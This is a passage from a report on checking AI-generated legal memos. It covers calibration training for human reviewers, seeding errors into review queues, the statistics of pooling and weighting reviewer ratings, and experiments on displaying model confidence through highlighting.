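Feedback may not fully explain these overestimates. Physicians may also overstate the risk of pneumonia out of caution, because missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. But clinicians also overestimated the risk in a survey about hypothetical patients, who could not be harmed. According to AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, attending physicians put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, compared with 46% to 65% in the medical literature. After a negative X-ray they said 50%, compared with 10% to 19%.

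The St. Louis experiment also shows that a well-practised skill can be narrow. Winkler and Murphy asked the same forecasters for the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges in the area. Their forecasts averaged 24%, but at least one gauge recorded rain 33% of the time. In 59 of the 771 sets, they rated rain somewhere in the area as less likely than rain at one particular gauge, which is impossible. Their daily work was forecasting rain at a single point, which the Weather Service normally checked at one official gauge.

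Lawyers could easily make the same mistake. If a reviewer correctly gives each of a memo's 20 claims a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the reviewer should give the whole memo only a 36% chance of being free of errors. Practice on single claims won't necessarily teach reviewers to rate a whole memo accurately.

### What an hour of training achieves

The best evidence on training comes from forecasts of world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

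In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to no training, training in imagining scenarios, or training in probability. Each course took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. The researchers also assigned people to work alone, alone while seeing how others had forecast, or in teams. Forecasters received the same payment regardless of accuracy, but could see their scores and a leaderboard.

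These are the average Brier scores of people who worked alone. The scale runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used elsewhere in this report, so always stating 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.50:

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
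| Year 2, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Training cut the scores by 6% to 10% and improved both calibration and resolution. It made less difference in teams in the second year. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week of that year and had the same score in the last week.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports results from four years of the training, which was revised each year but always took less than an hour. Probability training improved Brier scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. The comparison covers only people who answered more than 30 questions, so it is weaker evidence about those who lost interest. The average scores printed for the fourth year favour the untrained group, but the text reports the opposite, so two numbers were probably swapped.

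The benefit lasted through each tournament year, about eight to ten months. Chang and colleagues revised the course annually, so this isn't evidence that one session works for several years. A firm that repeats the training once a year would stay within what the experiments tested.

Some parts of the course seem to have helped more than others. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and forecasts that used comparison classes were more accurate. A legal reviewer's comparison class might be the holdings that the same model attributed to appeal courts, together with the share that proved wrong. This evidence is only a correlation, and careful forecasters may have been more likely to tick that box.

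Experience alone did little to improve accuracy. Chang and colleagues found that forecasters returning from an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, even though they had seen their earlier scores. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days in the first two years, so forecasters often learned the outcome long after they had forgotten their reasoning.

The tournament's forecasters were fairly well calibrated overall but did worst when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% made during the first fifth of a question's open period were right only about 70% of the time. Reviewers of mostly correct text will often give ratings near the top of the scale, so their training needs to concentrate on that range.

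### Whether the skill carries over

A reviewer trained on tax memos may later work on employment contracts. The tournament results give some reason to expect the training to carry over, because it was general and the questions ranged from wars to economic statistics. But all the questions were about future events, and in other experiments calibration carried over less easily.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgements each, with feedback on their calibration. Nearly all the learning took place after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

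Glenberg, Sanocki and Epstein (1986), in *Enhancing Calibration*, tested whether people could judge how well they had understood a text. Feedback from a practice test improved those judgements only when the practice test drew on nearly the same knowledge and skills as the real one. A general quiz about capitals and dates may teach lawyers what 90% confidence means, but they still need practice with legal claims from the model their firm uses.

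Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) raise a more basic doubt about training in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, suggesting that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. They show that people who know the outcome of every earlier event should expect to be calibrated, but that people without such feedback should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a model misreads one statute and repeats the mistake in ten claims. Given what they know, a reviewer might reasonably rate each claim 90% likely to be correct, then look badly calibrated on that batch when all ten turn out to be wrong.

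Their argument is a good reason not to blame a reviewer for one bad batch. It is less persuasive against training, because a firm that acts on ratings of 90% needs about 90% of those claims to be right, whatever the reviewer could reasonably have believed. It also supports prompt feedback, since a reviewer who learns that the first claim about the statute was wrong can lower the ratings of the other nine.

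### A practice session for reviewers

The firm already has 1,000 labelled claims, which are enough for three practice sessions and a test:

1. The reviewer rates 200 claims, with the same time and tools as in ordinary work, and can't change a rating once it is in.
2. The software shows which claims were wrong, with the passage from the case or statute that settles each one.
3. The reviewer sees a reliability diagram of their own ratings, with the number of claims at each point.
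4. The reviewer repeats this twice with claims from other memos, then rates a last 200 without feedback.

Three sessions match the number in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's shorter experiment. At 30 seconds a claim, each session takes about an hour and 40 minutes. Reviewers can skim a claim in 30 seconds but can't look it up, so the test measures first impressions. If they normally open each cited case before rating a claim, they should do the same in the test and rate fewer claims.

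Suppose a reviewer rated 60 claims at 95% and 51 were correct. The diagram shows 85% accuracy, with nine errors where the reviewer expected three. In future, the reviewer should rate claims that feel like 95% closer to 85%. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes the same adjustment for someone whose 80% answers are right only 65% of the time. The correction should be approximate, because 51 out of 60 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 74% to 92%.

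Lowering every 95% rating to 85% doesn't improve the ranking of claims, just as recalibrating a software score doesn't. To rank claims better, reviewers have to learn what the errors look like, which is why the second step shows them the source. Sorting the missed errors by type would also help. For example, a reviewer who missed eight misread holdings but no invented cases would know to check holdings more carefully.

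If the firm already converts a reviewer's ratings with a fitted mapping, it should refit the mapping after training. Otherwise it will correct the same overconfidence twice. The reviewer will have learned to give a lower rating, such as 85%, and the old mapping will lower it further.

### Seeded errors at the real rate

After training, the firm can keep measuring reviewers by mixing seeded items into their normal work. Seeds made up for the purpose are often too easy to catch, such as an invented case with an odd name. A model's real mistakes tend to be subtler, such as citing a genuine case that decided a slightly different point. The simplest source of realistic errors is the 100 wrong claims the lawyers have already found.

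It is tempting to make half the seeds wrong, because a set with 10% errors gives little practice at catching them. But reviewers also learn from the seeds how often the model is wrong. Suppose an unfamiliar case name accompanies 60% of wrong claims and 20% of correct ones. What the reviewer should conclude depends on the error rate:

| | Share correct when 10% of claims are wrong | Share correct when 50% are wrong |
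|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name | 75% | 25% |
| Familiar name | 95% | 67% |

If a reviewer trained on the second column and used its numbers in ordinary work, their ratings would average 57%, although 90% of the claims are correct. Their Brier skill score would be −1.25, far worse than if they had rated every claim 90%, even though they had learned the warning sign perfectly. Multiplying the odds of each rating by nine would correct the ratings, but only if the reviewer had fully learned the false error rate.

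Rating practice should therefore use the real error rate, about 20 errors in 200 claims. The firm can run separate error-spotting drills with as many errors as it likes, if it tells reviewers that the drills are not a normal sample and doesn't ask them for probabilities.

Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeds but not which claims they are. The seeds should arrive in the usual format and at ordinary times of day, and the firm should retire them once reviewers could recognise them. The firm also has to list every planted error so that software can remove them all before a memo reaches a client.

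### How little 40 claims prove

Suppose a reviewer gives 40 claims a rating of 95%. If the reviewer is calibrated, two of them should be wrong on average, but the number will vary by chance. For independent claims, the binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching four or six errors:

| True accuracy of claims rated 95% | 4 or more wrong | 6 or more wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (calibrated) | 14% | 1.4% |
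| 90% | 58% | 21% |
| 85% | 87% | 57% |

Four errors are twice the expected number, but a perfectly calibrated reviewer will make at least that many about one time in seven. Six errors are much better evidence of overconfidence, but a firm that waits for six will miss four out of five reviewers whose claims are wrong twice as often as they say. About 22% of all reviewers who are that overconfident will make two errors or fewer and look perfectly calibrated.

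Error counts are also easy to misread when a firm tests a whole department. Among 20 calibrated reviewers, there is a 24% chance that at least one will make six or more errors, and a 95% chance that at least one will make four or more. A partner who singles out the reviewer with the most errors may therefore be picking someone who is calibrated.

The only real remedy is to collect more claims. With 200 claims rated 95%, flagging reviewers who make 18 or more errors would wrongly flag a calibrated reviewer about 1% of the time and catch one whose true accuracy is 90% about 70% of the time. At ten such claims a week, collecting 200 takes 20 weeks. If several come from the same memo, the firm needs still more, as it did when it measured the model. Until then, a poor result is a reason for more practice and shouldn't affect anyone's pay.

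A single surprising outcome is even weaker evidence of forecasting skill. Mellers and colleagues describe a question about whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at the base rate of about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, although training and teamwork had improved forecasts overall.

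Over a long record, though, real differences between people appear. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants in the same tournament and found individual skill surprisingly consistent over time. The top 2% of forecasters in the first year stayed ahead in the second. Part of that lead came from effort and from working with other strong forecasters. The researchers had put them together in elite teams, where they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

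### Pooling several ratings

When several reviewers rate the same claim, their mean rating has a lower Brier loss than the average of their individual losses. The difference equals the variance of their ratings, whether the claim is right or wrong. Suppose three lawyers give a claim 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the claim is correct, their losses average 0.070 and the loss of their mean rating is 0.054. If it is wrong, the figures are 0.603 and 0.588. The best of the three lawyers may still have a lower loss than the mean rating.

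Pooling ratings makes most sense for claims that nobody can settle quickly. If a lookup would settle a claim in six minutes, three lawyers who each spend two minutes rating it take just as much time without settling it. Pooling is therefore more useful for judging whether a case supports an argument than for judging whether the case exists.

An analyst can average the probabilities or their log-odds. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to ratings near 0 or 1. The three ratings average 0.77 the first way and 0.79 the second. Either result may be too cautious, because if each lawyer noticed a different reason to trust the claim, their combined confidence should be higher than any one lawyer's.

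Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a number above 1, which moves the pooled probability away from 50%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists better aggregation among the reasons the Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd. The project's best formula weighted forecasters differently, gave older forecasts less weight and extremized the result.

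Copying that formula directly could do harm in a law firm. With a factor of 1.5, it would raise the three lawyers' 0.79 to 0.88. But 90% of claims are correct, so a lawyer who says 0.6 has found a reason for doubt, and the pool should move away from 0.90, not away from 0.50. Writing $b$ for the base rate, $p_i$ for the ratings and $n$ for the number of reviewers, a suitable formula is

$$\text{logit}(q) = \text{logit}(b) + \frac{a}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\text{logit}(p_i)-\text{logit}(b)\big]$$

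| Assumption about the three lawyers | $a$ | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| All saw the same evidence | 1 | 0.79 |
| Their evidence overlapped heavily | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Each had entirely separate evidence | 3 | 0.40 |

If the lawyers' reasons were separate, a claim that all three rated above 50% would be more likely wrong than right. But lawyers reading the same memo mostly see the same evidence, so the best $a$ is probably nearer 1 than 3. As with any recalibration, the firm should fit $a$ on labelled claims and test it on other memos.

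Reviewers can also talk before the firm pools their ratings. Researchers developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) for expert judgements in fields such as conservation. Each person studies the question and gives a private first estimate. A facilitator then shows everyone the estimates without names, and the group discusses its reasons and evidence. Each person then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. The group doesn't have to agree, so nobody needs to give in to a senior partner.

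The tournament's first-year results support the discussion step. Teams were more accurate than people who only saw others' forecasts, who were more accurate than people working alone. Discussion also makes ratings more alike, so the firm should keep the first estimates to measure individual reviewers and to check whether the second round improved on them.

### Cooke's performance weights

If some reviewers are better than others, their ratings could count for more. The best-known method is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis. Experts first answer questions whose answers the analyst knows, usually by giving a low, a middle and a high value for a quantity. The true value should fall below the low value 5% of the time, above the high value 5% of the time, and 45% of the time on each side of the middle. An expert's weight is then

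$$w_i \propto C_i \times I_i \quad \text{if } C_i \ge \alpha, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $C_i$ is the calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. $I_i$ measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, and $\alpha$ is a cut-off below which the analyst ignores the expert.

The weights can change sharply on little evidence. With ten questions, an expert gets a calibration score of about 0.83 if one correct answer falls below their range and one falls above, but about 0.10 if two fall below and two above (assuming the other answers split evenly around the middle values). Two more misses therefore reduce the expert's weight by a factor of about eight.

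Critics suspected that such weights merely fit the test questions. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, computed the weights from the others, and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test is unfair because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises the expert's weight on that same question. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke held out larger groups of questions in 33 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them.

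That is good but not conclusive evidence of some benefit outside the fitting sample. The comparison used Cooke's own measure of quality, and the held-out questions resembled those used to set the weights. The questions an organisation needs answered may be harder.

Yes-or-no ratings contain less information per question than a range does, so a law firm needs more of them to compare reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each rate 40 claims at 95%, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 90%. The worse reviewer has about a 14% chance of making fewer errors than the better one, and about a 12% chance of making the same number. It is therefore sensible to start by weighting reviewers' ratings equally. After several hundred claims per reviewer, the firm could move part of the way towards weights based on performance and check on new memos whether the pooled ratings improve.

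### When the truth comes late or never

The firm cannot look up the answer for some claims, such as a memo's statement that an argument is "well supported" or its prediction of how a court will read a new statute. Two families of methods are designed to reward honest ratings without a known answer, by comparing reviewers' ratings with one another.

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. In its simplest form, a person who answers $k$ scores

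$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the share who gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is the person's prediction of that share, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer $k$. The second part rewards accurate predictions. The first rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of reviewers call an argument unsound and the group predicted 15%, "unsound" earns ln 2, or 0.69.

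Honesty is rewarded because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. A lawyer who spots a flaw has some reason to think others will spot it too, so she should expect "unsound" to be more common than the whole group predicts. Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group of people who start from the same beliefs, update them correctly, and draw the same conclusions about others whenever they hold the same opinion. A panel of five lawyers may not meet any of these conditions.

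In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, reviewers give only a rating. The firm converts each rating into a forecast of what another reviewer will say and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The conversion requires a model of how reviewers behave. Suppose 90% of claims are correct, and reviewers call 95% of correct claims and 40% of wrong ones "sound". The forecast chance that a colleague will say "sound" is then 93% if the reviewer says "sound" and 64% if the reviewer says "unsound". A reviewer gets the best expected score by rating honestly, provided the colleague is honest too.

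Reviewers can also settle into an equilibrium in which everyone approves every claim unread. Each forecast of 93% then comes true, and the Brier loss is about 0.006, whereas honest reviewers, who sometimes disagree, would average 0.086. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a remedy in 2013. It rewards two people for agreeing on the same item but subtracts the agreement expected between their answers to different items, so approving everything earns nothing.

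Such corrections don't help when reviewers share a misconception. Suppose ten reviewers rate the false 30-day deadline from the appeal memo, and all have forgotten the exception for federal agencies. They all call the claim sound and expect the others to agree. Peer prediction gives them nearly the best possible score. The truth serum gives them a score close to zero, which doesn't reveal that anything is wrong.

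If one of the ten remembers the 60-day rule, peer prediction penalises her for disagreeing, with a loss of 0.13 instead of 0.006. The truth serum could reward her, since 10% of the group called the claim unsound and its members might have predicted only 2%. But a lone reviewer who was unexpectedly wrong would earn the same reward. Both methods measure how opinions are distributed, and lawyers who trained together, or who check claims with the same AI assistant, may agree for reasons unrelated to the law.

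### Settling a random sample instead

Paying experts to check a small sample of claims thoroughly usually works better for a firm than either method. For example, after the reviewers have rated 1,000 difficult claims, the firm draws 50 at random. Two senior lawyers, who don't see the ratings, use the statutes and cases to decide whether each claim is correct. At half an hour per claim for each lawyer, this takes 50 hours in total.

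Reviewers don't know which claims the firm will sample, so a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty on all of them. If the firm pays for accuracy, it can multiply the payment on the sampled claims by 20 to keep the expected reward unchanged. This makes the reward more variable, so private feedback may again be better than money.

The firm has to draw the sample of claims at random. Claims on which reviewers disagree are worth settling too, but the firm should count them separately, because a sample of disputed claims would miss every mistake the reviewers share. Waiting for courts to decide has the same problem, since parties mostly litigate points already in dispute.

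Senior lawyers can share a misconception with the people they supervise, but they are more likely to notice it because they have to read the rule and cite the passage that supports their view. Choosing one of the two senior lawyers from another department also helps. Fifty claims is a small sample for measuring any one reviewer, and it gives the model's accuracy a margin of error of about eight percentage points. It is more useful for finding a common mistake. If 2% of the claims repeat the same wrong rule, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them 64% of the time, and three monthly samples together will include one 95% of the time.

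## Showing model confidence to reviewers and deciding what to check

A firm with a tested confidence score and trained reviewers can get two numbers for every claim, the software's confidence and the reviewer's rating. It still has to decide whether reviewers should see the software's number while they work, and which claims to check. Experiments give little support to the obvious design, which colours each word by its token probability.

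### Highlighting code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company up to ten minutes each to correct three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. One program had no highlights, one had tokens with a probability below 0.694 highlighted, and one had the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit highlighted. To find those tokens, the researchers had given each program to six other people and noted what at least four of them changed. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same number of characters.

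| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | | 74% | 35% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers worked faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the low-probability ones (p = 0.003). It is less certain that they worked faster than with no highlights (p = 0.066), although the time limit may have hidden part of the difference. With the likely-edit highlights, their edits were also more localised, and they added less new code than when they had no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability tokens had no clear benefit on any measure.

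Low probabilities mostly marked places where the code could have continued in several ways, such as the start of a function or the name of a new variable. In one program whose main fault was an extra "0", the low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "class" and "return", while the likely-edit highlights marked only the "0".

The likely-edit highlights had an unfair advantage because they came from people who had already repaired the same programs. They show how much accurate highlights could help, but software working on new code would have to predict the edits. Some programmers also complained that a highlight didn't tell them what to change. *LLM-FACETS* shows the alternative tokens when a user points at a word, which would at least let the user see whether the alternatives differ in fact or only in phrasing.

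### Translators and car buyers

Accurate highlights don't always save time. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 professional translators, 24 of whom corrected the same machine translations in the main experiment. Some worked without highlights, and the others saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, a trained error detector, or edits that at least two of three other translators had made.

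No kind of highlighting made translators consistently faster, and even highlights based on human edits were only modestly better than automatic ones. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with highlights to their speed in a later task without them. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on biomedical texts, by a factor of up to two, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts, by a factor of up to three. Practice and text difficulty may explain some of this, because the task without highlights always came last and used different texts. Each kind of highlighting was tested with only three translators per language, and differences in individual speed mattered more than the highlighting.

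*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) found that colouring by confidence did help people who used a language model to research product questions, such as which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. With coloured warnings, they spotted wrong information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions. The task probably suited highlighting unusually well, because one wrong figure could decide the answer and anyone could look that figure up. A legal memo has some claims like this, such as dates and sums of money, but a misread holding is spread over a whole sentence.

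### Words, reasoning steps or the whole answer

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three displays in an experiment with 192 people who had no medical occupation. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of them wrong. They could follow the links in the answer or search the web before deciding. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty, and the other three saw these displays:

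| Display | Source of the score | Main difference from no display |
|---|---|---|
| Red shading on words | Token probabilities | Agreement with the AI rose from 67.4% to 73.0% |
| Diagram of reasoning steps, each with a score | Percentages stated by the model | Fewer people opened links (31.8%, down from 55.7%) or searched the web (24.7%, down from 34.2%) |
| One bar for the whole answer | A percentage stated by the model | Less confidence in their own answers |

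None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading words raised agreement with right answers from 82.7% to 88.6% and with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. Because half the answers were wrong, the gain from agreeing with more right answers and the loss from agreeing with more wrong ones cancelled out.

In a law firm where 90% of the answers were right, the same shift would raise accuracy from about 79% to 84%, although people would still accept more of the wrong answers. The firm would adopt the display if it judged it by overall accuracy, but not if it went by the errors reaching clients.

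People who saw the diagram may have treated it as a substitute for checking. They relied on it but did not agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. The size of the drop in link-clicking is uncertain because the same paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers are both well below 31.8%. Web searches also fell, which likewise suggests that people checked less.

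The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the displays also differed in other ways. The heat map used token probabilities, while the diagram and the bar used percentages the model generated as text, and the three look very different. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail calls for its own method and display. That makes the comparison realistic, but a firm that put generated percentages on single words might get a different result. They also didn't calibrate the scores, and calibrated scores might have helped people more.

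### Confidence labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles.

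Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label was helpful, meaning high confidence with right advice or low confidence with wrong advice. It rose by only 2 points on the seven puzzles where the label was misleading. People were more likely to give up a correct answer when wrong advice was labeled "high", and more likely to ignore right advice when it was labeled "low".

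Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but some wrong claims get high scores even when the scores are calibrated. Their labels differed mainly in discrimination, meaning how well they separated right advice from wrong. The helpful labels did this perfectly, which no real score does. The result therefore shows how strongly people follow a label and how much they could gain from a very good one. The two groups also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the gap.

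### Business summaries at Accenture

The consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT tried highlighting in ordinary office work. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that 140 of Accenture's research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles from ChatGPT output. *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* (Stackpole) describes three kinds of highlighting: purple marked text that matched the prompt or other sources, orange marked possible errors, and blue listed details that the model had left out.

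People who saw all three colours found more errors and omissions than those who saw none, but took longer. A version with only the error and omission marks gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that some added friction can increase accuracy without significantly increasing the time taken. The trial is encouraging, but it is hard to weigh against the others because these public accounts give no effect sizes and Chakraborty is an Accenture executive.

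The highlights also included information besides model confidence. A list of omissions gives a reviewer information that token probabilities can't, because missing words have no tokens. For a law firm, a list of the client's questions that a memo leaves unanswered might be more useful than any colouring of the text.

In a follow-up survey, the groups with highlights were no more likely than the others to say they had become more aware of which errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to find errors. The survey result doesn't establish that, because people could have used the highlights well without learning anything that would help them when there were no highlights.

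### Why unmarked text looks safe

People who use spelling checkers learn that a word without a red line is probably fine. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers of a partly highlighted answer may similarly assume that someone has checked the rest. If the law firm highlighted the 150 claims with miscalibrated scores of 0.70 or lower, it would mark 35 of the 100 errors. A reviewer who trusted the 850 unmarked claims would miss the other 65.

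In the programming experiment, highlighting likely edits made programmers edit the marked tokens more, with no sign that they edited the unmarked ones less. Programmers with highlights left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged. Calculating from the overall figures gives about 87% for the same tokens among programmers without highlights. That group left a smaller share of all tokens unchanged, 79.3%, because the total includes the marked tokens, which needed more editing.

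Programmers may have relied too much on the highlights in one program. Deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in a rare case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with likely-edit highlights submitted this incomplete repair, about the same share as in the other groups (three of ten and two of 11). These three took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes for those who made the same mistake in the other groups. Only eight people made the mistake, so the difference in time is at most weak evidence of overreliance.

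Reviewers can check answers faster and still miss many errors. *HoT* (2025) highlighted the facts that supported each step of a model's reasoning. People who saw the highlights checked answers in nearly 25% less time, but they recognised only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 84% of the right ones.

A display can make the risk in unmarked text explicit. For example, a note at the top of each memo could read "About 8 in 100 unmarked claims are wrong", based on the 65 errors in 850 claims. The firm should also reserve green ticks for claims that a person has looked up. However, warnings can lower people's opinion of the whole system. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested several ways to improve people's use of model advice, cautions that uncertainty displays can make people reject advice in general instead of helping them choose when to follow it.

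### Rating first, score second

The firm can avoid some of these problems by showing the score only after the reviewer has formed an opinion:

1. The reviewer rates the claim without seeing the score, and the software saves this private rating.
2. The software shows the recalibrated score as a frequency, such as "5 in 100 claims with this score were wrong".
3. The reviewer may change the rating, and the software saves the new rating separately.

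The private rating reflects what the reviewer noticed in the text. If the reviewer sees the model's score first, they may skim the claim and report something close to the score. The firm then couldn't tell whether the reviewer agreed with the score or copied it.

A revised rating may be better than the private one only because the reviewer looked twice. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) controls for this in its experiment with a group who could revise their answers without seeing anything new. The firm could do the same on a random tenth of its claims. If reviewers improve as much on those claims as on the ones where they see the score, the improvement comes from the second look rather than the score.

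Private ratings of 1,000 claims take more than eight hours at 30 seconds each, so a firm may want them only where they could change a decision.

### Combining the two numbers

The private rating and the score can both contain useful information. The reviewer may know that a statute has changed, while the score may reflect uncertainty that doesn't show in the prose. Logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, can find how much weight each deserves. Let $r$ be the private rating, $s$ the recalibrated score and $b$ the base rate. The combined probability $q$ is then

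$$\text{logit}(q) = \text{logit}(b) + \beta_1\big[\text{logit}(r)-\text{logit}(b)\big] + \beta_2\big[\text{logit}(s)-\text{logit}(b)\big]$$

This is the formula for pooling several reviewers, but with a separate weight for each source, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The firm fits and tests these weights in the same way as a recalibration mapping.

Both weights are 1 if the rating and the score are calibrated and provide separate evidence. More precisely, among correct claims the rating must tell nothing about the score, and the same must hold among wrong claims. In practice the two usually overlap, because an odd case name can worry a reviewer and also lower a token probability. With a base rate of 90%, the table compares separate evidence with invented weights of 0.8 for the reviewer and 0.5 for the score:

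| Private rating | Recalibrated score | Combined, separate evidence | Combined, overlapping evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

In the last row, two mild doubts add up to a serious one, which an ordinary average of 0.75 would miss.

The revised rating can't replace the private rating in this formula, because it already reflects the score. Suppose a reviewer has no opinion about a claim, sees a score of 0.95 and enters 0.95. If the firm treats the two numbers as separate evidence, the odds that the claim is correct become 19 × 19 / 9, or about 40 to 1. The estimated chance of error falls from 5% to 2.4%, even though the reviewer added no information about the claim.

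Fitting the regression to revised ratings would reduce this double counting, but the weights would then depend on how much reviewers copied the score, which could change whenever the display does. The revised ratings are still worth testing as forecasts on their own. If they have a lower Brier loss than the formula on labelled claims, reviewers are combining the evidence better than the regression does, and the firm should use the revised ratings.

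### When a check is worth its cost

Whichever probability the firm uses, it needs a rule for acting on it. Let $p$ be the chance that a claim is wrong, $L$ the cost of missing an error and $C$ the cost of a check. If a check catches every error, it is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a check costs the firm $10 (six minutes at $100 an hour) and a missed error costs $400. The firm should check any claim whose chance of error is above 10/400, or 2.5%. That includes a claim that is 97% likely to be right, since its chance of error is 3%.

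The model's miscalibrated score for 600 claims is 0.98, which implies a 2% error rate, just below the threshold. The firm therefore skips checking them and saves $6,000. But 5% of them are wrong, so the firm misses 30 errors that cost $12,000. With a recalibrated score of 0.95, the firm would have checked these claims under the same rule.

If a missed error costs only $150, the threshold rises to 6.7%. The 30 errors then cost $4,500, less than the $6,000 saved, so skipping the group is the right choice. These are the total costs for all 1,000 claims:

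| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors missed | Total at $400 per error | Total at $150 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | 100 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Skip only the 600 claims at 0.98 | $4,000 | 30 | $16,000 | $8,500 |
| Check everything | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Correcting a miscalibrated score changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the stated error rate and the real one. For the firm's 600 claims, that means a threshold between 2% and 5%, which corresponds to a missed error that costs between $200 and $500.

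When a missed error costs $400, recalibration can't bring the total cost below $10,000, because every group's error rate is above the break-even rate of 2.5%. Better discrimination could, for example if private ratings split the 600 claims into 450 with nine errors and 150 with 21. The first group's error rate is 2%, so the firm can skip it. Checking the other 550 claims costs $5,500, the nine missed errors cost $3,600, and rating the 600 claims takes five hours, or $500. The total is $9,600, so the ratings save only $400.

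The firm should also allow for uncertainty in the 5% estimate. If the claims were independent, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 7%. With the within-memo correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the range widens to about 2% to 8%, which includes both thresholds. Labelling more memos would help most when a decision is this close.

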